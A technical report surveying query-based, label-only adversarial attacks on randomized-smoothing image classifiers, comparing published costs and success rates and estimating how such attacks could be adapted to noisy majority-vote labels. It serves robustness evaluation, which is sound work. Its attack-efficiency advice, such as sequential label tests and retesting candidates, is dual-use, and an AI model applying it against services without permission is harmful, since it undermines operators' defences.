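Park and colleagues calibrate the network by comparing its top-class probability with sampled votes on held-out images and choosing an amount to subtract from that probability. If the reduced probability is above one half, the network's label matches the ideal smoothed label with a stated probability, which is at least 75% in their main comparison. This guarantee requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration images, but an attacker's queries do not come from that distribution. The guarantee also does not apply where the reduced probability is one half or less, which includes the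 region around the network's own two-class boundary.

Their main experiments measure certified accuracy, certified radii and computing cost, but not resistance to attacks. An evaluator who also has access to the sampled classifier should therefore test the final perturbation on it with new votes.

When a method stops voting early, its answers can still be independent, but n varies from image to image, so the band does not have one fixed width. Two such methods in the comparison by Park and colleagues averaged 5,883 and 7,281 votes per CIFAR-10 image, instead of 10,000. Random-number generators can also be faulty. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) shows that smoothing certificates can be badly wrong when the random numbers are unsound.

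### A test for the evaluator

The following procedure is the author's own. It uses plain majority labels and assumes that the evaluator has permission to test the service and already knows roughly where the boundary is and how wide the band should be.

1. **Look for disagreement.** Choose about five images along the line, spaced w apart across the boundary, and send each one 20 times. With independent noise, at least one image is within 0.5w of the boundary, and the chance that its 20 answers all agree is below 0.1%. If every image gets 20 identical answers, the service is repeating itself.
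2. **If the answers repeat, try near-copies.** Take an image next to the point where the label changes and send 20 versions, each with one pixel value changed by one level. Mixed labels suggest that the noise depends on the image, or that the service stores its answers to exact repeats. Identical labels suggest one fixed noise set or a deterministic surrogate.
3. **If the answers vary, test blocks of repeats.** Choose an image that gets each label 30–70% of the time. Send it in 20 blocks of 50 queries, with each block in one quick burst and a pause between blocks. For each block, record the fraction of answers that are the original class.
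4. **Compare the variances.** Let q be the overall fraction. Independent answers give the block fractions a variance of about q(1 − q)/50, the binomial value. Divide the observed variance by this value. With independent answers, the ratio falls outside the range 0.47–1.73 only about 5% of the time.

If answers within a block have correlation ρ and the blocks are independent, the expected ratio is 1 + 49ρ. For ρ = 0.05 this is 3.45, and the test detects the correlation about 96% of the time. Suppose q is 0.48 and the block fractions have a variance of 0.0165. Independent answers would give a variance of 0.0050, so the ratio is 3.3 and the estimated ρ is 0.047. The 1,000 answers therefore provide about as much information as 300 independent ones.

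A high ratio does not prove that the service shares noise, because the operator may have updated the model during the test, or different servers may run different versions. Rerunning the blocks in a different order and at different times of day is more useful for checking this than repeating the test on an image far from the boundary, where the answers vary too little to settle the question.

A ratio close to zero suggests that the classifier is reusing noise in a short cycle. If it rotates through three noise sets, for example, every block of 50 answers contains almost the same number of each label. The evaluator can confirm a cycle of three by checking that each answer always matches the one three places later.

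The block test cannot detect a permanent pool of noise sets from which the service picks at random. Given a fixed pool, repeats of one image are independent, but their average converges to the average over the pool rather than the one fresh noise would give. With a pool of 20 noise sets, however, the fraction of original-class answers changes across the band in steps of 5 percentage points, whereas fresh noise would give a smooth curve. About 400 repeats at each position give a standard error of 2.5 points, which is enough to show the larger jumps.

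To test whether different images share noise draws, the evaluator can send two images near the boundary in the same batch 400 times. If both get each label about half the time and their noise is independent, their labels agree in about 50% of the batches, with a standard error of 2.5 points. A correlation of ρ raises the agreement to about 50% + ρ × 50%, so 400 pairs can detect a correlation of roughly 0.1 or more. The two images should differ by much less than w, because shared noise has less effect on agreement when the images are farther apart.

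## What complete attacks have cost in experiments

The two main experiments with complete attacks reached conclusions that seem to conflict, mostly because they used different attacks, query budgets and numbers of votes per label. In 2021, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that randomized defences offer almost no extra protection against label-only attacks. A year later, Maho and colleagues found that smoothing hinders such attacks, especially when the defender takes few votes.

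### PopSkipJump with a growing budget

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested PopSkipJump on 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They took ordinary deterministic networks and randomized their answers in four ways: drawing the label at random from the network's output probabilities, switching off a random share of the network's units for each query (*dropout*), adding Gaussian noise to the input, and randomly cropping and resizing the image. They kept only images that the network still labeled correctly at least 75% of the time under one of the cropping settings, so the results exclude images with very unreliable labels.

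The separate MNIST test with randomly replaced labels also included the Boundary Attack, an older label-only method that takes random steps along the boundary and keeps those that bring it closer to the original image while the label stays wrong. Each cell gives the median distance from the original image to the boundary in the direction the attack found, followed by the median number of queries:

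| Attack | No labels replaced | 5% replaced | 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopSkipJump | 0.60; 14,270 | 0.63; 17,856 | 0.65; 17,931 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.61; 12,844 | 2.16; 13,333 | 3.67; 13,108 |
| HopSkipJump, three repeats | 0.59; 38,532 | 0.75; 42,009 | 1.32; 40,813 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.46; 27,560 | 15.58; 27,561 | 15.84; 27,551 |
| Boundary Attack, three repeats | 0.49; 82,665 | 15.60; 82,716 | 15.90; 82,677 |

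The distances can be compared with each other but not with those in other studies, because a shorter table in the same paper lists them at one hundredth of these values, with no explanation of the difference.

Without noise, the Boundary Attack found the shortest perturbations but used about twice as many queries as the other two attacks. With 5% of labels replaced, its perturbations were 34 times as long, and taking the majority label from three repeats of each query made no difference. That majority is wrong at most 0.7% of the time (author's calculation), so even rare errors seem enough to ruin this attack.

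HopSkipJump's query count hardly changes with noise because its schedule fixes the number of probes. Thirty-two rounds, the number Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used in their main comparisons, take about 12,330 probes at the default settings. The remaining queries, about 16 per round, go to the bisection and the step size, which is what an MNIST image requires (author's calculation). Noise therefore lengthens HopSkipJump's perturbations, while PopSkipJump uses more queries to keep its perturbations short. A comparison that reports only query count or only perturbation length can make one of the attacks look unaffected by noise.

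PopSkipJump needed only about 26% more queries in this test, but smoothing noise can add far more because it affects labels most at the inputs the attack queries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that, at high levels of the four main kinds of noise, an attack may need a million queries, about 70 times the noise-free count on MNIST. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's vision API allowed in 2019, a million queries would take more than nine hours.

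After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump's median distance was nearly the same for every kind and level of noise, and close to HopSkipJump's on the deterministic network. The claim that randomized defences add almost no robustness refers to this distance. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also conclude that whether an attack is feasible depends greatly on the noise level, because noise can increase the number of queries by orders of magnitude. Such noise can therefore help an operator who limits or charges for queries, but it does not remove the small perturbations that a patient attacker can find.

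The PopSkipJump paper also compared its attack with attacks that had full access to the model's gradients, using 100 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images and labels drawn from the output probabilities. PopSkipJump's perturbations were about as short, although the gradient attacks did not face any noise. This makes it less likely that PopSkipJump's perturbations were much longer than the shortest that 2021 methods could find. The comparison does not cover smoothing noise, for which exact gradients were not available.

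The smoothing test used one vote per query (n = 1), so it does not directly show how PopSkipJump performs against a majority vote. For the same σ, taking the majority of 100 votes narrows the noisy band to about one eighth of its width, so the attack should need fewer queries. But operators who want useful certificates choose a much larger σ, which widens the band again.

### Unadapted attacks on a majority vote

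Maho and colleagues attacked a majority vote. They used 200 random images from ImageNet's validation set and a ResNet-50 as the base classifier. Smoothing reduced its accuracy by 3% at σ = 0.05 and by 12% at σ = 0.15. They also retrained the network on noisy images and smoothed it with σ = 0.25, which again reduced accuracy by about 12%.

In the experiments, HopSkipJump, SurFree and RayS each used up to 2,000 label queries. SurFree assumes that the boundary is smooth and uses its geometry to choose new points along it, without estimating the boundary normal. RayS searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original image. None of the three was designed for classifiers whose label for the same image can vary randomly.

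**More noise did not give more protection.** The retrained network at σ = 0.25 was as accurate and as hard to attack as the original network at σ = 0.15, even though its certified radii were larger. Against RayS, it was easier to attack than the original network without smoothing.

Using fewer votes hindered all three attacks more. This agrees with the formula for the noisy band, which widens as the number of votes, n, falls. The settings that give the largest certificates are therefore not the ones that best obstruct these attacks.

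RayS suffered least because it depends less on finding an exact boundary point. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a search saves queries. For each new direction, the attacker first queries the point at the shortest boundary distance found so far. If the label there is correct, the boundary is farther away in that direction, and the attacker discards that direction. Otherwise, the attacker uses binary search to measure the shorter distance.

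An error in that binary search gives RayS a wrong distance but does not determine which direction it tries next. In HopSkipJump, such an error can also spoil the estimate of the normal. Noise can still make RayS discard a good direction if the first check returns a wrong answer, or reject good directions later if it underestimates a distance (author's inference).

The perturbations in these experiments were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. For a certified radius of 0.3, that means a length of at least 9, or an average change of about six levels on the 0–255 scale for every pixel value (author's calculation). The certified radii may be far smaller than the distance to the nearest misclassified point, or the attacks may have stopped far from that point.

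The small budget makes the second explanation likely for at least part of the gap. Maho and colleagues chose 2,000 queries to let the attacks reach their full potential, having seen good results within 1,000. But 2,000 queries allow only eight complete rounds of HopSkipJump on an ImageNet image (author's calculation from the default settings). In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) ran HopSkipJump for longer on an undefended ResNet-50, and the average perturbation length fell from 4.43 at 5,000 queries to 2.34 at 10,000 and 1.28 at 20,000. So the attack was still improving long after 2,000 queries, even with exact labels.

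### Why the conclusions differ

PopSkipJump models the noise, enlarges its probes and sends as many as its formula requires. The attacks in the ImageNet study treated every noisy label as exact and stopped at 2,000 queries, about one seventh of what PopSkipJump needed on MNIST without noise. ImageNet images also require about 49 times as many probes as CIFAR-10 images for the same accuracy.

The 2022 results show that smoothing obstructs existing attacks that have a small query budget. The 2021 results show that an attacker who expects noise and can make many more queries can still find short perturbations, at least on small images with one vote per label. Neither study tested an attack designed for noise on a classifier that takes a majority vote, which is the most important case for deployed smoothed classifiers.

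The formulas for the boundary normal give a rough estimate of that missing result. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image is at a distance of about 1 from a flat boundary, with σ = 0.25 and n = 100. With the probe radius that PopSkipJump lists for CIFAR-10, an attack needs about 89 times as many probes as it would with exact labels, or about 1.1 million queries over 32 rounds. Tripling the probe radius would lower the number to about 130,000. These are the author's estimates, which keep the distance fixed at 1 and leave out the line searches. The actual number probably depends heavily on the probe radius and on the image's distance from the boundary.

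### Defences that add noise once

Some defences add a little Gaussian noise to each query and return a single answer without voting. This is equivalent to smoothing with n = 1, though usually with a much smaller σ. Byun and colleagues' *Small Noise Defense*, for example, uses σ = 0.01 or 0.001.

The width of the noisy band makes it possible to compare such defences with a majority vote. For σ = 0.25, the following numbers of votes give a band as wide as a single draw of smaller noise (author's calculation, for a flat boundary):

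| σ of the single draw | Votes at σ = 0.25 for the same band |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 98,000 |
| 0.01 | about 980 |
| 0.02 | about 250 |
| 0.05 | about 40 |
| 0.07 | about 20 |

The comparison covers only how random the labels are near the boundary. The larger noise can also move the boundary, and a network trained with noise already has a different boundary.

On CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues attacked 1,000 images and counted an attack as successful if the perturbation was no longer than 1.0. With 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 89.2% of images without noise and on 22.7% with noise of σ = 0.01. The noise lowered accuracy on unattacked images only from 91.3% to 90.6%.

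The effect was larger on ImageNet, where they used 250 images, 20,000 queries and a limit of 5.0. With σ = 0.01, HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 99.6% to 8.4%. Sign-OPT, which estimates how the distance to the boundary changes with direction, fell from 88.0% to 7.2%. GeoDA, which assumes that the boundary is nearly flat near the image, fell from 72.0% to 7.6%. All these attacks were unadapted, so the results show the same weakness that Maho and colleagues found.

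### What repeated queries change

Byun and colleagues then had HopSkipJump send every CIFAR-10 query T times and use the most common label. For the attack, this is equivalent to querying a smoothed classifier that takes T votes per label, except that the attacker has to request the extra runs. Their results can therefore also show how an unadapted attack performs as the number of votes changes. The table gives its success rate after 10,000 majority labels. The band widths and this interpretation of the results are from this report's author.

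| Noise σ | Answers per majority label | Half-width of band, w | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 81.9% |
| 0.01 | 20 | about 0.003 | 46.6% |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 0.004 | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5 | about 0.005 | 29.3% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 22.7% |

The success rate falls steadily as the band gets wider, which agrees with the ImageNet finding that attacks do worse when the classifier uses fewer votes. At σ = 0.25 and n = 100, w is 0.031, wider than in any of these cases. At that σ, the classifier would need about 12,000 votes to match the band from 20 repeats. An unadapted HopSkipJump should therefore do badly against typical smoothing settings, unless the perturbations it needs are also much longer.

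The 81.9% success rate at σ = 0.001 is surprisingly high. For an image at distance 1 from the boundary, an attack with the probe radius from the original HopSkipJump paper would need about 29,000 times as many probes as it would without noise (author's calculation). Byun and colleagues used the implementation in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, which may have used a larger radius. Results for "HopSkipJump" are hard to compare without checking the radius in the code, because the same noise can affect two versions very differently.

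The fairest test of repetition compares attacks with the same total number of queries. Byun and colleagues' success rates at σ = 0.01 can be arranged that way:

| Total queries | No repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | – | – |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 27.3% | – |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | – | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | – | – | 46.6% |

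Byun and colleagues conclude that repetition is of limited use because it lowers the success rate at equal budgets. This is true at 10,000 queries, but at 50,000, five repeats do as well as none, and at 200,000, HopSkipJump with twenty repeats succeeds on 50% more images than without repeats. Noise defeats the attack without repeats at almost any budget, and a twentyfold increase in queries raises its success rate by only about eight percentage points, whereas the attack with repeats keeps improving as the budget grows.

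Byun and colleagues also measured how often a single draw of noise changed the label of the images that the attack sent. The share rose from 19% without repeats to 41% with twenty, and it was only 12% in the long runs without repeats. On the boundary, the share would be about 50%, so the increase probably means that the attack was staying closer to the boundary, where it needs to be (author's interpretation). They instead treat the lack of a decrease as further evidence that the defence is hard to evade, but repetition cannot make a single draw less noisy.

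They also argue that the average answer under noise can differ from the network's answer without noise, so even unlimited repeats may not recover the original network. This is correct, but it does not protect a smoothed classifier, because its intended answer is the majority answer under noise.

Repeating each query ten times, and so using ten times as many queries, raised the Boundary Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 20.0% to 32.9%, but Sign-OPT and GeoDA stayed at about 22% and 12%. One attack's failure with repeated queries is therefore weak evidence of how another would do with the same number of queries.

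Repeating queries also gives mixed results for attackers who see scores. Qin and colleagues gave such attacks 10,000 queries against single-draw noise of 0.02. On ImageNet, ten repeats per query cut the failure rate of Square, an attack that changes randomly chosen square patches, from 35.3% to 17.1%. The failure rate of NES, which estimates a gradient, rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%. With ten repeats, NES can query a tenth as many distinct points on the same budget. When Qin and colleagues multiplied its budget by ten, its failure rate fell to 69.1%.

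Adding the noise inside the network has a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues tested noise in the hidden layers and noise in the input against attacks including SignFlip, a label-only attack that limits the largest change to any pixel value. SignFlip flips the signs of randomly chosen entries of the perturbation while shrinking that limit. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of an undefended VGG19 network to 6.4%. Accuracy under attack was 76.5% with noise in the hidden layers and 86.0% with noise in the input. Both defences lowered accuracy on clean images by just under three percentage points.

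They also found that RayS was more effective than their score-based attacks, even on the defended networks. RayS also performed well in the ImageNet study, although the two studies measured perturbations differently. An evaluator who can run only a few unadapted attacks should therefore include both RayS and HopSkipJump.

Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition with score-based attacks. With noise added to the input of a ResNet-50, accuracy under the Square attack was 52.9% after 1,000 queries. Repeating each query ten times lowered accuracy to 35.0% with the same number of queries, and to 13.3% with 10,000. These attacks average scores, so label-only attacks should benefit less from the same number of repeats.

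### PopSkipJump on a limited budget

In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) tested PopSkipJump, an attack designed for noise, against a single-draw defence under a threat model that limits the number of queries. They chose PopSkipJump because it was the only attack in their survey that allowed for random answers. On CIFAR-10, noise of σ = 0.07 raised accuracy under this attack by almost 13%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by almost 30%.

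Smaller noise lowered clean accuracy less but also gave less protection. σ had to stay below 0.02 to keep clean accuracy, but accuracy above 70% under PopSkipJump required σ = 0.05. These networks had not been trained on noisy images, which reduces the loss of accuracy considerably, as it did for the ImageNet network at σ = 0.25.

This result is consistent with PopSkipJump's nearly constant distances in 2021, because the attack in those tests could make the extra queries that noise required. Under a fixed query limit, the attack stops earlier, so some images that would eventually get a wrong label count as correctly classified. The protection then comes from the query limit as much as from the noise.

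Zimmer and colleagues propose adding noise only when the network's confidence in its answer is below a threshold. Most ordinary images get confident answers and so avoid the noise, but a label-only attacker has to query images near the decision boundary, where confidence is low. Adding this method to several existing defences improved accuracy under PopSkipJump by up to 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2%.

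An evaluator could tell such a system from a majority vote by repeating queries at points along a line. The system's answers would become completely consistent as soon as the confidence passed the threshold, while a majority vote's answers would become gradually more consistent with distance from the boundary (author's inference).

### The label-only results side by side

The table lists the main label-only results, all published between 2021 and 2023. Success rates depend on each study's perturbation limit, so they are comparable only within one dataset and study. The PopSkipJump rows all have n = 1. The only study of a classifier that takes its own majority vote used unadapted attacks.

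| Study and attack | Dataset | σ | n | Adapted to noise? | Query budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, PopSkipJump | MNIST, 5% or 10% of labels replaced | None | 1 | Yes | No fixed limit; medians of 17,856 and 17,931 | Distance 5% and 8% longer than without noise |
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, PopSkipJump | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Several levels | 1 | Yes | No fixed limit; up to a million at high noise | Distance about the same as without noise |
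| Maho and colleagues, HopSkipJump, SurFree and RayS | ImageNet | 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 | Several values | No | 2,000 | Perturbations at least 30 times the certified radii, and longer with fewer votes |
| Byun and colleagues, HopSkipJump | ImageNet | 0.01 | 1 | No | 20,000 | 8.4% success, compared with 99.6% without noise |
| Byun and colleagues, HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 1 | No | 200,000 | 31.0% success |
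| Byun and colleagues, HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 1 | 20 repeats per query | 200,000 | 46.6% success |
| Zimmer and colleagues, PopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 1 | Yes | Fixed limit | Accuracy under attack up by almost 13%, clean accuracy down by almost 30% |

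## Methods that reduce the query count further

Newer label-only attacks need far fewer queries than HopSkipJump on deterministic classifiers. Much of the reduction comes from using fewer labels for each decision, so a wrong label does more damage. Most published tests of these attacks used classifiers without noise, so the claims in this section about smoothed classifiers are this report's extrapolations unless a measurement is cited.

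### Comparing two directions at one distance

RayS uses binary search to measure how far away the boundary is in each promising direction, which takes about 10 queries. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *ADBA*, replace this measurement with a comparison. Their attack limits the largest change to any pixel value, so a direction is a choice of plus or minus for every pixel value, and the distance r is the size of the change. Each round has four steps:

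1. Take the best direction so far and flip the signs in one block of pixel values, then separately in the next block. This gives two candidate directions.
2. Query both candidates at the shortest distance found so far. If neither is misclassified, discard both.
3. If exactly one is misclassified, keep it as the new best direction.
4. If both are misclassified, try a shorter distance. Keep adjusting the distance until the two labels differ, then keep the misclassified candidate and that distance.

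A trial distance works best when each candidate's boundary is equally likely to be nearer or farther. If the two boundary distances are independent, the labels then differ half the time, so a comparison takes two tries on average, or four queries. ADBA-md, which chooses distances this way, averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round on six networks.

Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images per network, with a query budget of 10,000 and a maximum change of 0.05 to each pixel value. On a ResNet-50, ADBA-md averaged 686 queries and succeeded on 99.5% of images, compared with 1,244 queries and 98.8% for RayS. Across the six networks, ADBA-md used 42–63% as many queries as RayS (author's calculation).

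The attack's printed pseudocode contains an error because it changes the trial distance before recording the old one as a limit of the search range. If both candidates are misclassified at r and neither is at r/2, the pseudocode next tries r/4, although the boundaries lie between r/2 and r. Implementations can avoid this error by following the description in the text, which gives the correct next distance, 3r/4.

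When answers are noisy, one wrong label can make the check in step 2 accept a bad candidate. On the ResNet-50, ADBA-md ran about 198 rounds and so checked about 395 candidates. If every candidate fell short of the boundary by 2w, where w is the half-width of the noisy band, about nine would still pass (author's calculation). Each could replace a better direction, which the attack would never recheck.

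Smoothing hindered RayS less than the other attacks in the 2022 ImageNet tests, but ADBA may not share this advantage, because it uses even fewer labels per direction. Wang and colleagues leave a defence based on random image transformations to future work.

### How many labels a noisy comparison takes

Suppose that, at the trial distance, one candidate is misclassified 55% of the time and the other 45%. On a flat boundary, this means that their boundaries lie about 0.25w apart, measured perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker wants to pick the better candidate with at most a 5% chance of error. With independent labels, the normal approximation gives two answers, depending on the test:

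- **A separate majority for each candidate.** Each majority has to fall on the correct side of 50% with 95% probability. This takes (1.645/0.05)² × 0.2475 ≈ 268 labels per candidate.
- **A comparison of the two counts.** The attacker only needs to know which candidate was misclassified more often. This takes (1.645/0.10)² × 0.495 ≈ 134 labels per candidate, or 268 in total.

A sequential test uses fewer labels on average. The attacker queries both candidates in pairs, ignores pairs with equal labels and stops when one candidate leads by a fixed number of wins. ADBA in effect stops at a lead of one. For the 55% and 45% candidates, the results are (author's calculation):

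| Lead needed to stop | Better candidate chosen | Average labels, both candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 4 |
| 3 | 77% | 32 |
| 5 | 88% | 76 |
| 8 | 96% | 148 |

The lead a candidate needs to win depends on the smallest difference in boundary distance worth detecting. If the distances differ by w, a lead of two is enough and takes about 10 labels. If they are equal, a lead of eight takes about 256 labels, but then it doesn't matter which candidate wins. If both candidates get the same label several times in a row, the trial distance is probably outside the band, and the attacker should move it as ADBA does.

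If all 198 rounds on the ResNet-50 needed a lead of eight, the attack would use about 29,000 labels instead of 686. Most rounds would probably need fewer labels, because many candidates are clearly worse than the current best.

Noise also removes part of ADBA's advantage over RayS. An attacker who knows the band's shape needs about 135 labels per candidate to rank two boundaries 0.25w apart by locating each one (author's calculation). Comparing counts takes almost exactly as many, so ADBA saves only the queries that RayS would use to reach the band.

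### Better starting directions and sign patterns

DPAttack, from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, improves both the starting direction and the search. RayS and ADBA start by changing every pixel value in the same direction. DPAttack instead splits the image into small blocks, measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies between blocks, and generates random noise with the same variances. It uses the signs of this noise as the starting direction, which takes no queries to construct.

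On an undefended ResNet-50, the method's average starting distance was 0.078 per pixel value, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's start and 0.363 for Gaussian noise. The ℓ2 distance was 28.9, compared with 49.4 for Gaussian noise, so the method could also start HopSkipJump or PopSkipJump closer to the original image.

The proposed explanation is that networks are most sensitive at the frequencies where natural images vary most. The reported correlations only partly support this. For brightness, the channel that affected the networks most, the correlation was 0.81 for a vision transformer but 0.03 for the ResNet-50. The starting direction still worked well on the ResNet-50, so its advantage there must come from something else.

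DPAttack then groups neighbouring pixel values with the same sign into runs, and flips the signs of whole runs or groups of runs. RayS and ADBA cut the image into equal blocks, which can split these runs and mix helpful sign changes with harmful ones. An ImageNet image has about 150,000 pixel values but only about 6,000 to 20,000 runs, depending on the block size.

The savings are largest at small budgets. With 200 ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 and the same limit of 0.05, the success rates were:

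| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 200 | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 200 queries, the difference between DPAttack and ADBA is within the sampling error for 200 images. A separate test with 500 queries measured how much each part of DPAttack contributes. On a vision transformer, adding the new start to ADBA's search raised the success rate from 75.5% to 77.0%, and using the new search as well raised it to 85.5%. On an adversarially trained network, the new start alone lowered the success rate from 45.0% to 37.0%, but the new start and new search together raised it to 50.5%. Smoothed classifiers also use specially trained networks, so the gains against them may be closer to the smaller gain on the adversarially trained network.

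DPAttack constructs its starting direction without using any labels, so label noise can't affect this step. A starting direction with a shorter distance to the decision boundary can save entire rounds, and each round takes more queries on a smoothed classifier. But DPAttack then uses about 15 queries to choose a block size, or 25 on adversarially trained networks, and a few wrong labels could lead to a poor choice. An attacker could avoid this by fixing the block size in advance.

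The search has the same weakness as ADBA. It also stores a candidate that succeeds when its partner fails, to compare with later ones. With noisy answers, some stored candidates would have passed by luck. The attacker should retest each candidate with fresh labels before storing it, and use the sequential test for comparisons.

### Momentum in ray search

Ray search minimizes f(θ), the distance from the original image to the boundary in direction θ. To estimate how f changes with direction, Sign-OPT adds small random vectors to θ. For each one, it queries a single point at the old distance f(θ) in the new direction. If that point is misclassified, the boundary is closer in that direction. The attack then sums the random vectors, each with a sign set by its label, much as HopSkipJump does.

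Xu, Cheng and colleagues add momentum in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025). Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a second direction that accumulates earlier updates. In each round it mixes the two directions, estimates the slope of f at the mixture and uses the estimate to update both. They prove that, for an idealized version of the attack and a smooth, convex f, the error remaining after T rounds shrinks like 1/T². Their corresponding rate for a variant of Sign-OPT is (ln T)/T.

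The measured gains are less uniform. The table gives average ℓ2 perturbation lengths for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, all without noise. Inception-v4 is a convolutional network and Swin is a transformer.

| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
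| CGBA-H | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT in fewer dimensions | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| ARS-OPT with two surrogate models | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

On Inception-v4, ARS-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries onwards. It did much better in targeted attacks. On Swin, its average perturbation length after 20,000 queries was 6.96, compared with 19.95 for Sign-OPT.

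ARS-OPT can tolerate some errors in its sign labels because it averages them, but the labels become less informative as the ray approaches the boundary normal, where a small turn hardly changes the distance to the boundary. Without noise, a label still gives the sign of a tiny change. With a wide noisy band, the attack needs about 25 times as many labels at 10 degrees from the normal as at 60 degrees for the same accuracy (author's calculation, for a flat boundary).

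The size of each update depends on the difference between two boundary distances, which the attack finds by binary search. A single wrong answer can make either distance wrong. A noisy binary search for both fixes this, but when the distances are similar, their errors are large relative to the difference. If the distances differ by one half-width of the band along the ray, measuring the difference to within 10% takes about 310 labels per search. If they differ by a tenth of that half-width, it takes about 31,000 (author's calculation). Larger test steps reduce the number of labels needed until curvature makes the steps inaccurate, the same trade-off as for the probe radius.

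Momentum could help average out noise over several rounds, but the convergence proof does not cover noisy distances. Evaluators should not assume that the faster rate carries over to them until someone has tested it.

### Fewer dimensions and surrogate models

The largest savings in the table come from restricting the random directions or choosing some of them with another model. QEBA restricts the directions but is otherwise a version of HopSkipJump, so comparing the two comes close to testing the effect of the restriction directly. On Inception-v4, QEBA's average perturbation was 8.08 after 4,000 queries, while HopSkipJump's was 11.65 after 10,000.

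This saving should persist under noise and could grow. ARS-OPT's restricted version uses 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 dimensions, one sixteenth of Swin's 150,528 inputs. If these dimensions contain half of the boundary normal's squared length, estimating the normal to a given low cosine takes one eighth as many probes with exact labels, and one sixty-fourth as many on a smoothed classifier with a wide band (author's calculation, for a flat boundary and probes of the same length).

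Restricted probes also move farther across the boundary, which makes their labels less noisy and saves more queries. But the estimate always misses the part of the normal outside the chosen dimensions, and if that part is large, the restriction can increase the total number of queries. An evaluator who has the base classifier can estimate the normal with many probes and measure how much of it lies within the chosen dimensions.

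A *surrogate model* is a network that the attacker runs privately and uses to suggest directions. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* adds such directions to the random ones in ray search, and Xu and colleagues combine them with momentum. The benefit depends on the surrogate. On Swin, one ResNet-50 surrogate reduced ARS-OPT's average perturbation after 10,000 queries from 7.21 to 5.01, and adding a second, transformer-like surrogate reduced it to 3.23.

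The target's noise does not change a surrogate's gradients, but it affects how much weight the attack gives them, because the attack tests each gradient direction by measuring another pair of boundary distances on the target. A good direction changes the distance more, so it takes fewer queries to confirm. The attacker could also smooth the surrogate to make its boundary resemble the target's, but the published tests against defended networks used adversarially trained targets and unsmoothed surrogates.

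### Triangles and semicircles

Triangle Attack (2022) forms a triangle from the original image, the current misclassified point and a candidate, and uses the law of sines to place the candidate closer to the original. It does this without repeatedly returning to the boundary or estimating its normal. If the current distance is D and the angles at the original image and the current point are a and b, the candidate's distance is D sin b / sin(a + b). For example, angles of 10 and 60 degrees shorten the distance by about 8%. Xu and colleagues describe the attack but leave it out of their comparison, so their results don't show how many queries it saves.

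Triangle Attack moves to a candidate if the returned label is wrong. A false "misclassified" result therefore makes the next triangle start on the correctly classified side of the boundary. The older Boundary Attack also relies on single labels to decide each move, and it failed in the 2021 MNIST test when only 5% of labels were random. Triangle Attack would need repeated labels for each candidate it accepts, and an occasional line search to check that it is still near the boundary.

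CGBA (2023) searches for the boundary along a semicircle in a plane. Its variant CGBA-H reached an average perturbation size of 4.10 on Inception-v4 after 10,000 queries, compared with 11.65 for HopSkipJump. But CGBA-H also works in fewer dimensions, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the semicircle.

Searching along a semicircle can find a boundary point closer to the original image than searching along a straight line. If the semicircle's diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary point, the boundary is flat, and the semicircle's plane contains the boundary's normal, the semicircle crosses the boundary at the point nearest to the original image. A straight line from the current boundary point to the original image would only find the current boundary point again.

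With noise, the search along the semicircle becomes harder as the attack improves. If a is the angle between the current ray and the normal, the band's half-width is w/sin a along the semicircle (author's calculation), compared with w/cos a along a straight line. As a falls from 60 to 10 degrees, the half-width grows from 1.15w to 5.8w along the semicircle but shrinks from 2w to 1.02w along the line.

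The labels along the semicircle also don't follow a single S-shaped curve, because the misclassified stretch starts and ends on the boundary. For a diameter of 1, σ = 0.25 and 100 votes per label, every point on that stretch is within w of the boundary when the angle is below about 20 degrees. A noisy search would have to fit both crossings or switch to straight lines at small angles.

### Reusing the band's shape and batching queries

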